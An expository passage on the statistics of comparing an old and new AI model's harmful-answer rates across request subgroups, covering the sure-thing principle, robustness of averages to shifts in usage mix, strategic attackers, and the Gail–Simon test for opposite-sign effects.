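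The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a simpler counterexample in 1982, which does not involve sampling. He changed the election in Savage's story to one for mayor and assumed that buying the property would help the Democrat, whom the businessman considers a disaster for the city. Suppose the purchase is worth $1 million to him whoever wins, a Democratic mayor would cost him $20 million, and buying raises the Democrat's chance of winning from 40% to 50%. After the election, he would buy whoever had won. Before it, the expected value of buying is $1 million − 0.5 × $20 million = −$9 million, and that of not buying is −0.4 × $20 million = −$8 million, so he should wait. A release that attracts hard requests has the same structure, because the new model is better for each kind of request but makes the hard kind more common.

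Jeffrey and Pearl both repair the principle by restricting it, but they disagree about how far to go. Jeffrey limits it to cases in which the option has no tendency to bring about or prevent the event, and in which the event is also probabilistically independent of the option. Learning which option someone took must not change the probability of the event. Pearl considers this overkill. He requires only that

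P(B | do(f)) = P(B | do(g))

Here P(B | do(f)) is the probability of B if someone intervenes to bring about f. It can differ from P(B | f), the probability of B given the information that f occurred, because f and B may share a cause. With this condition, the principle also holds for subgroups. An action that makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup makes it more likely overall, as long as the action does not change the subgroups' shares. Individuals may move between subgroups if the shares stay the same.

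Jeffrey's condition can fail while Pearl's holds if the decision and the mix have a common cause. Suppose a developer tends to release models shortly before university exams, when hard requests rise from 10% to 50% of the total. Hard requests are then more likely given a release, so Jeffrey's condition fails. But the release does not cause the rise, so Pearl's condition holds, and Pearl's advice seems clearly better. During exams the new model gives 110 harmful answers per 10,000 requests and the old one would give 125. At other times the figures are 54 and 65. A developer that avoided releases because harmful answers are more frequent after them would only keep a worse model in use. A defender of Jeffrey could reply that the developer knows the exam dates. Once it takes them into account, its decision is no further evidence about the mix, and Jeffrey's condition holds too.

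The choice between probabilistic and causal independence is part of a larger dispute. The decision theory text *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that requiring probabilistic independence leads to evidential decision theory, which judges an option by what choosing it would indicate about the world. Requiring causal independence leads to causal decision theory, which judges an option by what it would bring about. Zaffalon and Miranda (2021), in *The Sure Thing*, support a causal condition with a different argument. They agree that the principle is not a truth of logic and can fail, but they derive it for causal settings from causal independence and a general requirement that preferences be coherent.

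In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow argues that anyone who wants stable advice from a decision theory has to give up the sure-thing principle. The advice of orthodox causal decision theory can change as a person makes up their mind, and he argues that no plausible theory without this instability satisfies the principle. The problem arises when a person's own inclination is evidence about the state of the world, for example because someone else has predicted their choice. This is unusual in comparisons of average safety, and Jeffrey's and Pearl's conditions each already rule out the more common problem of a release that changes its own mix of subgroups.

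When Pearl's condition fails, a new model that is safer in every subgroup is no longer guaranteed to be safer on average, but it may still be. For example, if the release raised the share of hard requests only from 10% to 15%, the rate would fall from 65 to 61. To find out whether the new model is safer on average, the developer has to estimate the shift in requests and recalculate the overall rate.

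### Subgroups that overlap

The businessman considers two results, exactly one of which will occur. Pearl credits *Conditioning and the Sure-Thing Principle* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 2005) with showing that the principle is valid only when the subgroups form a partition, meaning that every case belongs to exactly one subgroup.

Overlap is easy to miss in safety testing because topics are not exclusive. Suppose every request concerns health, money or both, with these effects:

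| | Share of requests | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Health only | 40% | +10 |
| Money only | 40% | +10 |
| Both | 20% | −35 |

The average effect is (0.4 × 10 − 0.2 × 35) ÷ 0.6 = −5 among all requests about health, and it is also −5 among all requests about money. Every request concerns at least one of these topics, and a developer that tested both would find the new model safer in each. Yet the average effect across all requests is 4 + 4 − 7 = +1, so the new model is more dangerous overall. The results differ because requests about both topics, where the new model is much safer, count toward both topic averages but only once toward the overall average.

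The same problem arises if a report lists results by language, by kind of harm and by age of user, and someone reads the lists together, because each request appears in all three. Each list may be a proper partition on its own. The developer can apply the principle to one list at a time, or to a table in which each cell combines one language, one kind of harm and one age group.

Omitting a subgroup is as serious as letting subgroups overlap. A model that is safer in every tested language is not necessarily safer on average if 5% of requests are in languages that the test left out.

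### Selective records

The proof takes the risks within each subgroup as given. If the process that creates the records distorts those risks, reweighting the subgroups will not correct the distortion.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem for AI systems that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a person's income exceeds $50,000. It uses causal diagrams to work out which results from a selected set of records also hold for the whole population, which depends on why some records are missing. If selection depends only on the subgroup or on features the system uses, the best predictor for the selected records is also best for the whole population, provided it takes the subgroup into account. This may not hold if selection depends on both the outcome and the subgroup.

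In one simulation by Pfohl and colleagues, records with a negative outcome had an 80% chance of entering the data in both subgroups. Records with a positive outcome had a 50% chance in one subgroup and a 25% chance in the other. The researchers trained predictors on the selected records and tested them on 20,000 cases from the full population. The results matched what they expected from the causal analysis. A score from such a predictor does not mean the same level of risk in the two subgroups, and the selected records do not show this difference.

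Their study compares one system's performance across subgroups, not two systems within each, but the problem also applies to a model release and may be worse there. Selection by subgroup is fairly harmless, because a developer that reviews a tenth of easy requests and half of hard ones still gets the right risk in each subgroup and can reweight. Selection by outcome distorts the recorded risks within each subgroup. Suppose reviewers catch every harmful answer from the old model but only half of those from the new one, because its mistakes are more plausible. The new model's recorded risks of 40 and 180 then correspond to true risks of 80 and 360, so it is more dangerous than the old model in both subgroups even though it appears safer in both.

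Selection by some other feature of the request falls between these cases. Pfohl and colleagues note that even when a predictor carries over to the selected cases, its average performance generally does not, because those cases may be easier or harder than the rest. A developer releasing a model could solve the problem by dividing the results by that feature, if it knew what the feature was. Pfohl and colleagues generally advise stating causal assumptions explicitly alongside subgroup results. For a developer, this would mean explaining how answers enter the records and whether that process is the same for both models.

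### Finer and coarser divisions

Dominance depends on the division. If the new model dominates the old one on a fine division, it also does so on any coarser one that merges some of the subgroups, provided that both models face the same mix. The effect in a merged subgroup is

(share A × effect A + share B × effect B) ÷ (share A + share B)

The merged effect is a weighted average of the effects in subgroups A and B. If neither effect is positive, the merged effect cannot be positive. If, in addition, one is negative and its subgroup receives some requests, the merged effect is negative.

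The reverse does not hold, because a subgroup's average effect can combine effects of opposite sign. In the example, the hard subgroup has an effect of −20. Suppose that half of its requests are in English, where the risk falls from 200 to 130, and half are in other languages, where it rises from 200 to 230. These effects of −70 and +30 average to −20. The new model dominates the old one when requests are divided into easy and hard, but not when the hard requests are also divided by language.

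Merging subgroups can therefore hide opposite signs. Dividing them further cannot remove opposite signs, because if a subgroup has an effect of +30, at least one part of it must have a positive effect, however the developer divides it. Sampling error aside, a finding that a release harms some subgroup will hold under any finer division, but a finer division could still reveal harm where the current one shows none.

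If each request were its own subgroup, dominance would require that the new model never give a harmful answer where the old one gave a safe one, and almost no release would pass. For example, if the two models' failures in the easy subgroup are independent, about 40 in every 10,000 easy requests get a harmful answer from the new model and a safe one from the old, even though the new model is safer for easy requests as a whole. Blocking a release for this reason alone would be unreasonable, because any two models with scattered failures would each fail the test against the other.

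How fine a division the developer needs depends on the claim it wants to support. To show that the new model is safer on average, a single division with dominance is enough, even a coarse one. The hidden harm to hard requests in other languages does not undermine that conclusion, because the −20 already includes it. To show that the release harms nobody the developer could have protected, it needs a division that separates every group it could recognise and treat differently. It should not make this stronger claim if it has shown only that the model is safer on average.

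### When the signs differ

In the first fictitious release, the effects are −20 and +30. The developer would prefer the new model for requests from subgroup 1 and the old model for requests from subgroup 2, so the sure-thing principle does not apply, just as it would not help a businessman who wanted to buy only if the Republican won. Savage remarked that people can seldom reach a decision with this principle. Developers can probably seldom decide on a model release by dominance across subgroups either, at least when requests are divided into detailed subgroups.

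When subgroup effects have opposite signs, the overall effect can be positive or negative, but it must disagree with at least one subgroup, and it disagrees with both if it is exactly zero. This differs from Simpson's reversal, in which the subgroup effects all agree. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay list the 27 possible combinations of results for two groups and their total, and they put the combinations in which the groups have opposite signs in separate classes from Simpson's paradox.

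Philosophers have argued over whether an average of conflicting effects is a causal effect. In 1983 Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober called it a "sorry excuse for a causal concept", and John Dupré defended it in 1984. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports Dupré's view. An average effect is a real effect on the whole population, even if the option has the opposite effect in many subgroups, but it may differ in another population.

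The failure of dominance therefore does not undermine the average effect of −10 or the decision to release, because that decision depends on the sum of expected harms, which does not require the subgroup effects to have the same sign. But the developer can no longer ignore the mix. In the first release, the new model is safer on average only if subgroup 2 is small enough. In the second, the developer could be completely wrong about the share of hard requests and still choose the safer model, as long as the release did not change that share.

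## How much the mix of uses can change before the decision reverses

The decision to release the first fictitious model depends on it being safer on average, which it is when 20% of requests fall in subgroup 2. But users change what they ask for, and businesses build products on the model that receive different mixes of requests, so the developer also needs to know for which other mixes the model would still be safer on average.

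When the subgroup effects stay fixed and only the shares change, the average effect is negative under every possible mix if and only if every subgroup effect is negative. If every subgroup effect is negative, the average is a weighted sum of negative effects and so is also negative, as in the earlier result about dominance. Conversely, a mix can put every request in a single subgroup, which makes the average equal to that subgroup's effect. So if the average is negative under every mix, each subgroup's effect must be negative.

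Dominance is slightly weaker because it allows some effects to be zero. It holds exactly when the average effect is negative under every mix that gives each subgroup at least some requests. If any subgroup had a positive effect, the average would become positive once that subgroup's share came close enough to 100%.

When subgroup effects have opposite signs, some mix of uses always reverses the decision. An individual customer's mix can come close to consisting entirely of subgroup 2. If subgroup 2 consisted of questions about debt, for example, a charity that ran a debt helpline on the model would send little else. The charity would be right to want the old model, even though the developer was right to prefer the new one for its traffic as a whole. The developer needs to know how far its own traffic is from a mix that reverses the decision.

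### The break-even share

Let s be the share of requests in subgroup 2. The average effect is

−20 × (1 − s) + 30 × s = −20 + 50s

This is zero when s is 40%, which is the break-even share. In general, with one subgroup that gains and one that loses,

break-even share = gain ÷ (gain + harm)

where both are sizes without a sign, here 20 and 30. Subgroup 2 now makes up 20% of requests, so its share would have to double. If the number of requests in subgroup 1 stayed the same, the number in subgroup 2 would have to grow about 2.67 times. That is also the severity weight at which the release stopped being worthwhile, because total harm depends on the number of harmful answers multiplied by their severity.

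The break-even share is only as reliable as the estimates used to calculate it. If the true harm in subgroup 2 were 60 rather than 30, the break-even share would be 25%, not far above the present 20%. Drawbacks of switching also lower the break-even share. If they were as bad as 5 harmful answers per 10,000 requests, the release would be worthwhile only if the average effect were below −5, which would require a share below 30%.

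### Measuring the distance between mixes

A single number describes the mix when there are two subgroups, but with three or more, many mixes bring the average effect to zero, and the developer needs a way to tell which is nearest to the current one. In a January 2026 draft, Spini proposes measuring the smallest change in the characteristics of the people affected that would overturn a claim about the average effect.

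To measure the size of a change, Spini uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over all subgroups of new share × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero if the two mixes are identical and positive otherwise. Each request drawn at random from the new mix has a ratio, which is the probability of its subgroup under the new mix divided by the probability under the old. The divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio. The larger it is, the fewer requests are needed to detect that the mix has changed.

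For the move from 80/20 to 60/40, the divergence is

0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 0.105

Spini proves that the nearest mix that overturns the claim always has the same form, called exponential tilting. Each subgroup's share is multiplied by a factor that depends only on its effect, and the results are rescaled to add up to 100%:

new share = old share × exp(λ × effect) ÷ T

T is the sum of old share × exp(λ × effect) over all subgroups, and λ is the number that makes the average effect zero under the new mix. The divergence is −ln(T). Spini's formula has a minus sign before λ because it is for claims that an average effect is above some threshold. The developer claims that the average effect is below zero, so the sign flips, and the shares of the most harmed subgroups grow the most. In the example, λ is about 0.0196 and T is about 0.901, which again gives a divergence of 0.105.

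The formula becomes useful when requests are divided more finely. Suppose, as before, that subgroup 1 consists of 64% of all requests with an effect of −30 and 16% with an effect of +20. λ is now about 0.013. The nearest reversing mix lowers the 64% to 46%, raises the 16% to 22%, and raises subgroup 2 from 20% to 32%. Its divergence from the present mix is 0.066. A finer division can never make the decision look more secure on this measure, because scaling both parts of subgroup 1 equally still gives the old 60/40 mix, at the old divergence of 0.105. The finer division only adds other mixes that bring the overall effect to zero, and some may be closer to the present mix. A developer that reports a reassuringly large divergence should therefore also report how finely it divided the requests.

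A simpler measure, such as the change in average conversation length, can miss a reversal. If the new model were worse for very short and very long conversations, a shift towards both could make it worse overall without changing the average length.

### The Oregon health insurance lottery

Spini applies the measure to Oregon's 2008 lottery, whose winners, uninsured low-income adults, could enrol in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. In 2012 Finkelstein and colleagues reported that winning increased the use of health care and eased financial strain. Other states might want to know whether to expect the same, but the participants were older, in poorer health and more often White than the national average.

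Spini divides them into 64 subgroups by six yes-or-no characteristics: whether they are White, are female, are over 50, have education beyond high school, live in an urban area, and smoke (a rough indicator of health). The last column below is the divergence of the nearest mix that would bring the average effect to zero.

| Outcome | Average effect of winning (standard error) | Smallest reversing change |
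|---|---|---|
| Outpatient visits | +0.0624 (0.008) | 0.424 |
| Out-of-pocket expenses | −0.0579 (0.008) | 0.327 |
| Mammograms | +0.0565 (0.012) | 0.173 |
| Prescriptions | +0.0259 (0.009) | 0.054 |

The effects on out-of-pocket expenses and mammograms are about equally large, but it would take a much bigger change in the population to overturn the result for expenses. The effect on prescriptions is nearly three standard errors from zero, which most researchers would call solid, yet a small change in the population could cancel it. Standard errors account for the chance of an unlucky sample from the same population but not for a change of population, so Spini suggests reporting the new measure beside them.

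To give the numbers a scale, Spini used census data to identify people in each state who would probably have qualified for the lottery, then calculated how far each state's mix diverged from the experiment's. The census has no figures on smoking, so the comparison covers only the other five characteristics. Oregon itself was the closest, at 0.127. Texas was at 0.184, California at 0.360 and Vermont at 1.61.

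If smoking added nothing to these distances, 24 states would be below 0.327, and the result on out-of-pocket expenses would be guaranteed to keep its sign there. The number of states would fall to 19 if smoking added 20% to the distances, and to three (Oregon, Washington and Colorado) if it doubled them. The assumption about smoking matters because smoking changes more than any other characteristic in the nearest mix that reverses the result, with the share of smokers falling from 63.5% to 53.8%.

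Even the figure of 24 may be too high. The estimate of 0.327 has a standard error of 0.102, so a cautious reader might use a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 0.16. That bound leaves the same three states even if smoking adds nothing. The result on prescriptions, at 0.054, is not guaranteed even for Oregon's eligible population.

A state beyond the limit loses the guarantee but might still benefit, because the measure is based on the most damaging change of a given size and most real changes are less damaging. In the fictitious release, if subgroup 2 disappeared, the divergence would be 0.223, more than twice the limit of 0.105, but the average effect would improve from −10 to −20.

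### How fast the mix of AI uses moves

A developer could compare its own limit with past changes in use. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) automatically classified a random sample of messages to OpenAI's chatbot. The share unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Counting only the split between work and other messages, that is a divergence of 0.084, or 80% of the distance to reversal in the fictitious release. Work messages more than tripled over the same period, but other messages grew eightfold. The shift came mainly from existing users changing their habits rather than from new kinds of users, so a developer could not have avoided it by keeping the same customers.

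Some changes are much faster. Anthropic (2026) found in its June Economic Index report that personal use of its Claude chatbot rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, a divergence of roughly 0.047. Use for narrow topics can change even more. Just before the American tax deadline in April, requests about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A test set drawn from one ordinary week would miss such a peak.

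Like the state figures, these comparisons show how far mixes can move, but not that they will move towards the harmed subgroup. The developer can monitor the mix, and in the example a large shift would be easy to detect. Spini shows that the divergence determines roughly how many observations a statistical test needs to detect a change. If subgroup 2 rose from 20% to 40% of requests, a test at the usual 5% significance level would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the change from a random sample of about 40 correctly labelled requests. A slow drift, or a change that the labels do not capture, would be harder to notice.

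### Worst-case subpopulations

Another way to test an average is to find how many of the people it covers could be left out before it changed sign. Jeong and Namkoong (2020), in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, calculate the average effect for the worst-affected subgroup that makes up at least a given fraction of the population. At 100%, this is the ordinary average effect. As the fraction shrinks, the calculation leaves out the people who gain most, so the average gets worse.

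In the fictitious release, the worst-affected half of requests consists of all of subgroup 2 (20% of the total) and part of subgroup 1 (30%). Its average effect is

(0.2 × 30 − 0.3 × 20) ÷ 0.5 = 0

The new model is safer on average for any set of subgroup 1 and subgroup 2 requests that makes up more than half of the total. In the half least favorable to the new model, subgroup 2 accounts for 40% of requests, which is the break-even share. With a finer division into three subgroups, the fraction of requests needed rises from a half to two-thirds.

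Jeong and Namkoong tried the method on survey data from 2009 about whether Medicaid made low-income adults in the western United States more likely to see a doctor. The average effect was positive and statistically significant, but it was not significant among the 80% with the smallest effects. Over the next decade, the population changed and the average effect lost significance, though it did not reverse. The groups that shrank, such as people who had been in the country for less than ten years, had larger effects. This is encouraging for the method, but it is only one case, and the study was not randomised.

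They contrast this with an experiment that asked half of 20,783 people about spending on "welfare" and the other half about "assistance to the poor". The wording had a significant effect even in the worst-affected 20%, so the finding should hold under most changes in who answers the survey.

Jeong and Namkoong's measure suits a developer that wants to make a promise to customers who each account for some part of its present traffic. Spini's is better for traffic that may change in unknown ways, because it doesn't limit how much any subgroup can grow. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) uses a similar method to search for changes in population or setting that would make a machine learning model unsafe to use. But it searches for high risk under one model, not an increase in risk from one model to the next.

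All these calculations need good estimates of the subgroup effects. In *Multi-Accurate CATE is Robust to Unknown Covariate Shifts*, Kern, Kim and Zhou (2024) focus on improving these estimates rather than on the worst case. They correct the estimates until the remaining errors roughly cancel out under a wide range of possible mixes. This should make the developer's prediction for a bad mix more accurate, but it doesn't make the release any safer under that mix.

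### Testing only the sign

Sometimes a developer only wants to know whether the sign of the effect will carry over to a new setting. It can then test the models in deliberately varied settings and assume that the effect in the new setting will lie between the smallest and largest effects it finds. Under that assumption, if the new model is safer in every tested setting, it is also safer in the new setting. The equivalence at the start of this section rests on the same reasoning, because the average effect over any mix of the tested settings also lies within that range.

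Requiring a clear result in every setting is demanding, so statisticians also use partial conjunction tests, which check whether the effect has the right sign in at least a given number of settings. Suppose tests in five languages give p-values of 0.002, 0.004, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.30 for the claim that the new model is safer. To test whether it is safer in at least four of them, the developer sets aside the three smallest p-values and doubles the next one, 0.015, because two p-values remain. The result is 0.03, which passes the 5% standard, but the claim for all five languages has a p-value of 0.30 and fails.

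The number of languages in which a new model is safer is useful evidence that the improvement is widespread, but it can't replace the break-even share because it ignores how many people use each language and how large the effect is. If the model is safer in four of five languages, the fifth could still account for half of all requests, or the model could be far more dangerous in it.

### When the effects move too

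So far, the subgroup effects have stayed at −20 and +30 while the shares changed. There is good evidence from social science that effects often change too. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analysed 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories repeated the same experiments at 65 sites. They used the result at one site to predict the result at another, adjusting for differences in participants' characteristics, such as age, gender, education and politics. The predictions missed too often, even though the laboratories were trying to run identical experiments. The paper also cites work by Lu and colleagues on welfare-to-work programmes, in which differences in participants explained less than 10% of the differences in results between sites.

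As long as the two models and their settings stay the same, the effect for an identical prompt does not change. If a subgroup's effect changes, the prompts within it have probably changed. For example, if the harmed part of subgroup 1 grew from 16% to 32% of all requests and the rest shrank from 64% to 48%, the effect in subgroup 1 would weaken from −20 to −10. The average effect would then go from −10 to −2, but a developer who tracked only the shares of subgroups 1 and 2 would miss the change, because those would still be 80% and 20%.

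Modest changes in shares and effects can together reverse the decision even when neither would alone. If subgroup 2 grew to 30% of requests and the effect in subgroup 1 weakened to −12, the average would be 0.7 × −12 + 0.3 × 30 = +0.6. So unless the developer has reason to think the effects are stable, 40% is better treated as an upper limit on subgroup 2's share than as a threshold below which the decision is sure to hold.

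More hopefully, Jin and colleagues also found that, on a standardised scale, the unexplained change in results was often smaller than the change in participants' observed characteristics. If that held for AI models, a developer could use the observed change in the mix of uses to judge how much the effects might have changed. But Jin and colleagues limit the finding to settings like theirs, where differences arise from many small accidents. It probably does not apply when a model reaches a new market, and developers certainly should not rely on it against people looking for the model's weaknesses.

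The calculations also leave out any use that did not appear in the tests. Spini rules such uses out by assumption, since data on the tested subgroups cannot be used to bound the effect in an untested one. A developer can still work out how harmful a new use would have to be to cancel the benefit. If it made up 5% of requests and the other uses kept their average effect of −10 per 10,000 requests, the new use would need an effect of +190 per 10,000. At 1% of requests, it would need +990. Effects that large seem unlikely for another everyday topic, but less so if the model gains access to tools or starts to act on a user's behalf.

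### Attackers who choose the weakest subgroup

A mix that drifts may move towards the harmed subgroup or away from it. Attackers move towards weakness on purpose. Someone who wants help with a crime can try several languages and ways of asking, then keep to the one where the model fails most often. If every request came from such a person, all requests would fall in the model's weakest subgroup, whichever model was in use. The comparison would then be

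highest subgroup risk under the new model − highest subgroup risk under the old model = 90 − 60 = +30

The release fails this test. The change in the highest risk equals the effect in subgroup 2 only because subgroup 2 has the highest risk under both models. Suppose instead that the old model's risks were 100 and 60 and the new model's were 80 and 90. The effects would still be −20 and +30, but the highest risk would fall from 100 to 90, so the release would pass. The developer needs only the effects when the mix is fixed, but also needs the level of risk in each subgroup when attackers can choose among them. Dominance is enough in both cases, because if no subgroup becomes riskier, the highest risk cannot rise.

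Counterterrorism researchers have long studied the difference between random dangers and those an adversary chooses. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, consider how to divide a limited budget among sites that need protection. Concentrating the money where it has the most impact is best when the danger is random, but when an adversary chooses the target, it is better to spread the money to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites.

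Real traffic contains both. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, give an attacker a probability q of being strategic, which means seeing the defences and choosing the target with the highest expected loss. Otherwise the attacker follows fixed probabilities. The same formula works for a release if q is the fraction of requests from people who seek out the weakest subgroup:

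- old model: 60q + 52 × (1 − q)
- new model: 90q + 42 × (1 − q)

The new model is worse if q is above 25%. When q is exactly 25%, subgroup 2 receives the strategic 25% and a fifth of the remaining 75%, which adds up to the break-even share of 40%.

Shan and Zhuang find that a defender generally does better by assuming a strategic attacker, even when the attacker is considerably more likely to be non-strategic. That advice may not apply to a release, because they model a government that can divide its budget among 47 American urban areas, while a developer must sometimes release to everyone or no one. If such a developer wrongly assumes that every user is an attacker, it forgoes a reduction of 10 harmful answers per 10,000 requests. If it releases because it wrongly assumes that no user is an attacker, it can add up to 30. Withholding the release is therefore better only if more than 25% of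 users are hunting for the chatbot's weakest subgroup, and a chatbot for the general public is unlikely to have anything close to that share.

The worst-case comparison makes sense for harms that mostly come from deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks. The relevant requests are then those of the attackers, and q may be close to 100% even if attackers are a tiny part of total traffic. The comparison also requires that attackers can find the model's weakness and get what they want from it. A fraudster, for example, gains nothing from poor safeguards on biology. The comparison is too strict for accidental harms, because people with health questions do not seek out the topic on which the chatbot gives the most dangerous advice.

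A developer that divides requests by language may need both comparisons. Most people write to a chatbot in a language they know well, so for bad medical advice the developer should weight each language by how much it is used. But an attacker can translate a request into whichever language has the weakest safeguards, so for help with hacking the developer should compare the two models using each one's results in its weakest language.

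If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them in subgroup 2 has about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once under the old model and a 60% chance under the new one. With 1,000 attempts, success is almost certain under either. The difference between 60 and 90 therefore matters little when an attacker needs only one harmful answer and can keep trying. In that case, the developer would do more good by limiting the number of attempts than by choosing between the models.

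## Establishing that subgroup effects have opposite signs

So far we have assumed the developer knows the effects are −20 and +30. In practice it has to estimate them from tests, and an unlucky sample can make a new model look more dangerous in a subgroup where it is safer. With many subgroups, this is almost certain to happen in at least one.

The best-known warning comes from ISIS-2, a trial of treatments for suspected heart attacks in 17,187 patients, published in 1988. Within five weeks, 9.4% of the patients on aspirin had died of vascular causes, against 11.8% of those on placebo. The investigators also divided the patients by star sign. Among patients born under Gemini or Libra, 11.1% of those on aspirin died, against 10.2% of those on placebo. For the other ten signs, the figures were 9.0% and 12.1%.

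Chance alone can easily make aspirin appear harmful for patients with a particular astrological sign. If aspirin works equally well for all 12 signs and each sign has a twelfth of the patients, any one sign has about a 7% chance of showing a higher death rate on aspirin, and there is a 56% chance that at least one sign will.

A conventional interaction test, which checks whether effects differ at all, gives a p-value of about 0.002 for Gemini and Libra against the other astrological signs. This p-value is valid only if someone chose those two signs before seeing the results. There are 66 possible pairs of signs, and multiplying by 66 to allow for the choice gives about 0.13, which is too large to support the finding.

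A developer can have far more than 12 subgroups. Suppose a new model lowers the risk by 10 harmful answers per 10,000 requests in every subgroup, and each estimate has a standard error of 10. About 16% of the estimates will then have the wrong sign. Anthropic's policy areas, languages and ways of access would produce 224 subgroups, so the new model would appear riskier in about 36 of them.

### The Gail–Simon test

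In 1985 the statisticians Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published a test for opposite signs. It starts from the assumption that there are none, so that the new option is either nowhere more dangerous or nowhere safer than the old one. The developer rejects this assumption only if the data contradict it strongly enough. Boos, Brownie and Zhang (1996), in *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction*, set out the calculation:

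1. Divide each subgroup's estimated effect by its standard error, and square the result.
2. Add up the squares for the subgroups where the risk rose.
3. Add up the squares for the subgroups where the risk fell.
4. Take the smaller of the two sums and compare it with a critical value.

The test uses the smaller sum because showing that the effects have opposite signs requires evidence of both harm and benefit. Even overwhelming evidence that the new model helps subgroup 1 is not evidence that it harms subgroup 2.

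Suppose the developer sends each model 80,000 prompts from subgroup 1 and 20,000 from subgroup 2, and that the results happen to match the true risks exactly. For n prompts per model, the standard error of an effect is

√{[old risk × (1 − old risk) + new risk × (1 − new risk)] ÷ n}

The table gives the results for this test and for one a tenth of the size, with effects and standard errors per 10,000 requests.

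| | Effect | Standard error | Effect ÷ standard error | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup 1, 80,000 prompts | −20 | 3.2 | −6.3 | 40.2 |
| Subgroup 2, 20,000 prompts | +30 | 8.6 | +3.5 | 12.1 |
| Subgroup 1, 8,000 prompts | −20 | 10.0 | −2.0 | 4.0 |
| Subgroup 2, 2,000 prompts | +30 | 27.3 | +1.1 | 1.2 |

For two subgroups, the critical value at the 5% level is 2.71. The large test gives a statistic of 12.1, which is strong evidence that the effects have opposite signs. The small test gives about 1.2, which is below the critical value, even though the new model is equally harmful in both tests. In the small test, subgroup 2 gets 12 harmful answers from the old model and 18 from the new one, and a difference of six could easily be due to chance.

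The critical value comes from a formula for the p-value, which SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, a manual for statistical software, builds from chi-square and binomial probabilities. For k subgroups and a statistic Q,

p = sum over h from 1 to k − 1 of [probability of h heads in k − 1 fair coin tosses × probability that a chi-square variable with h degrees of freedom exceeds Q]

With two subgroups, the p-value has only one term, half the probability that a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom exceeds Q. It equals 5% when Q is 2.71. The p-values for the two tests in the table are about 0.0003 and 0.14. With more subgroups, noise is more likely to produce a wrong sign in at least one of them, so the critical value rises to 4.23 for three, 5.43 for four and 6.50 for five. For the star signs, Q is only about 0.5, so ISIS-2 provides no real evidence that aspirin harms people born under particular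 signs.

Gail and Simon's example was a breast cancer trial that compared chemotherapy with and without the drug tamoxifen in four subgroups. In one subgroup, adding tamoxifen lowered the share of patients who were disease-free after three years by 16.3 percentage points. In the other three, it raised that share by 4.7 to 15.1 points. The estimates that Boos and colleagues reproduce give a statistic of about 4.3 for this outcome, short of the 5.43 needed for four subgroups. But if the outcome is the rate at which patients relapsed or died over the whole follow-up, the statistic is about 6.5, enough to conclude that the effects have opposite signs. Each subgroup's effect has the same direction on both measures, so the choice of outcome affected only the strength of the evidence. A developer should therefore choose its measure of harm before it sees the results.

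The test also assumes that the estimates for different subgroups are independent and roughly normal, with known standard errors. Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles (2014), in *Detecting Qualitative Interaction*, relay another statistician's warning that outliers may distort the test and that its usual critical values may be wrong for small samples. Counts of 12 and 18 are small enough for this to be a concern. If many prompts are near-copies of each other, the effective sample size is smaller than the number of prompts. But if the developer sends the same prompts to both models, the estimates may be more precise than the formula above gives, because the models will tend to fail on the same prompts.

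### How often the test misses real harm

Boos and colleagues like the idea of testing for opposite signs but show that the Gail–Simon test seldom detects them. They consider a trial at ten hospitals that is just large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting the treatment's average benefit. The treatment helps patients at eight hospitals and harms them at the other two by as much as it helps on average. The test has at most a 35% chance of detecting this, because all the evidence of harm comes from a fifth of the patients. If the treatment does harm at only one hospital, the chance is at most 22%.

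In one of their simulated trials, a standard test detected the average benefit 94% of the time, and the conventional interaction test detected that effects varied 77% of the time. The Gail–Simon test detected opposite signs 4% of the time. Statisticians usually advise running the Gail–Simon test only after the interaction test has found variation. Boos and colleagues worry that researchers who follow this advice will see that effects vary, fail to find opposite signs, and wrongly conclude that the variation is unimportant.

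In the fictitious release, the test with 100,000 prompts per model has about a 97% chance of detecting the opposite signs. With 10,000 prompts the chance is about 19%. Subgroup 2 limits the chance of detection because it gets only a fifth of the prompts, but the developer can change that share. With 20,000 prompts per model, the chance is about 41% if the developer divides them 80/20, as in real use, and about 57% if it sends 10,000 from each subgroup. It can still reweight the results to the real mix afterwards. The section "What further evidence is worth" discusses whether a larger test is worth its cost.

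### Showing that no subgroup is much worse

When the Gail–Simon test finds no significant evidence of opposite effects, the new model may still increase risk in some subgroup. To claim otherwise, a developer has to set a margin, the largest increase in risk it would tolerate, and assume that the new model exceeds it in at least one subgroup until the data rule that out. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test. The new model passes if the upper confidence limit for the increase in risk is below the margin in every subgroup. The developer can test each subgroup at the usual 5% level without correcting for multiple tests, because a model that exceeds the margin in any subgroup can pass only if the test in that subgroup wrongly puts it below the margin.

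Suppose the new model left subgroup 2 unchanged at 60 harmful answers per 10,000 requests, and the margin is 10. With 2,000 prompts per model and an estimated effect of zero, the upper limit is about +40, so the developer could not rule out an effect of +30, the harm in the original example. With 20,000 prompts per model, the upper limit is about +13, still above the margin. To have an 80% chance of passing, the developer would need about 74,000 prompts from subgroup 2 for each model. If there were 20 such subgroups, each with an 80% chance of passing, a model that made none of them worse would pass in all 20 only about 1% of the time.

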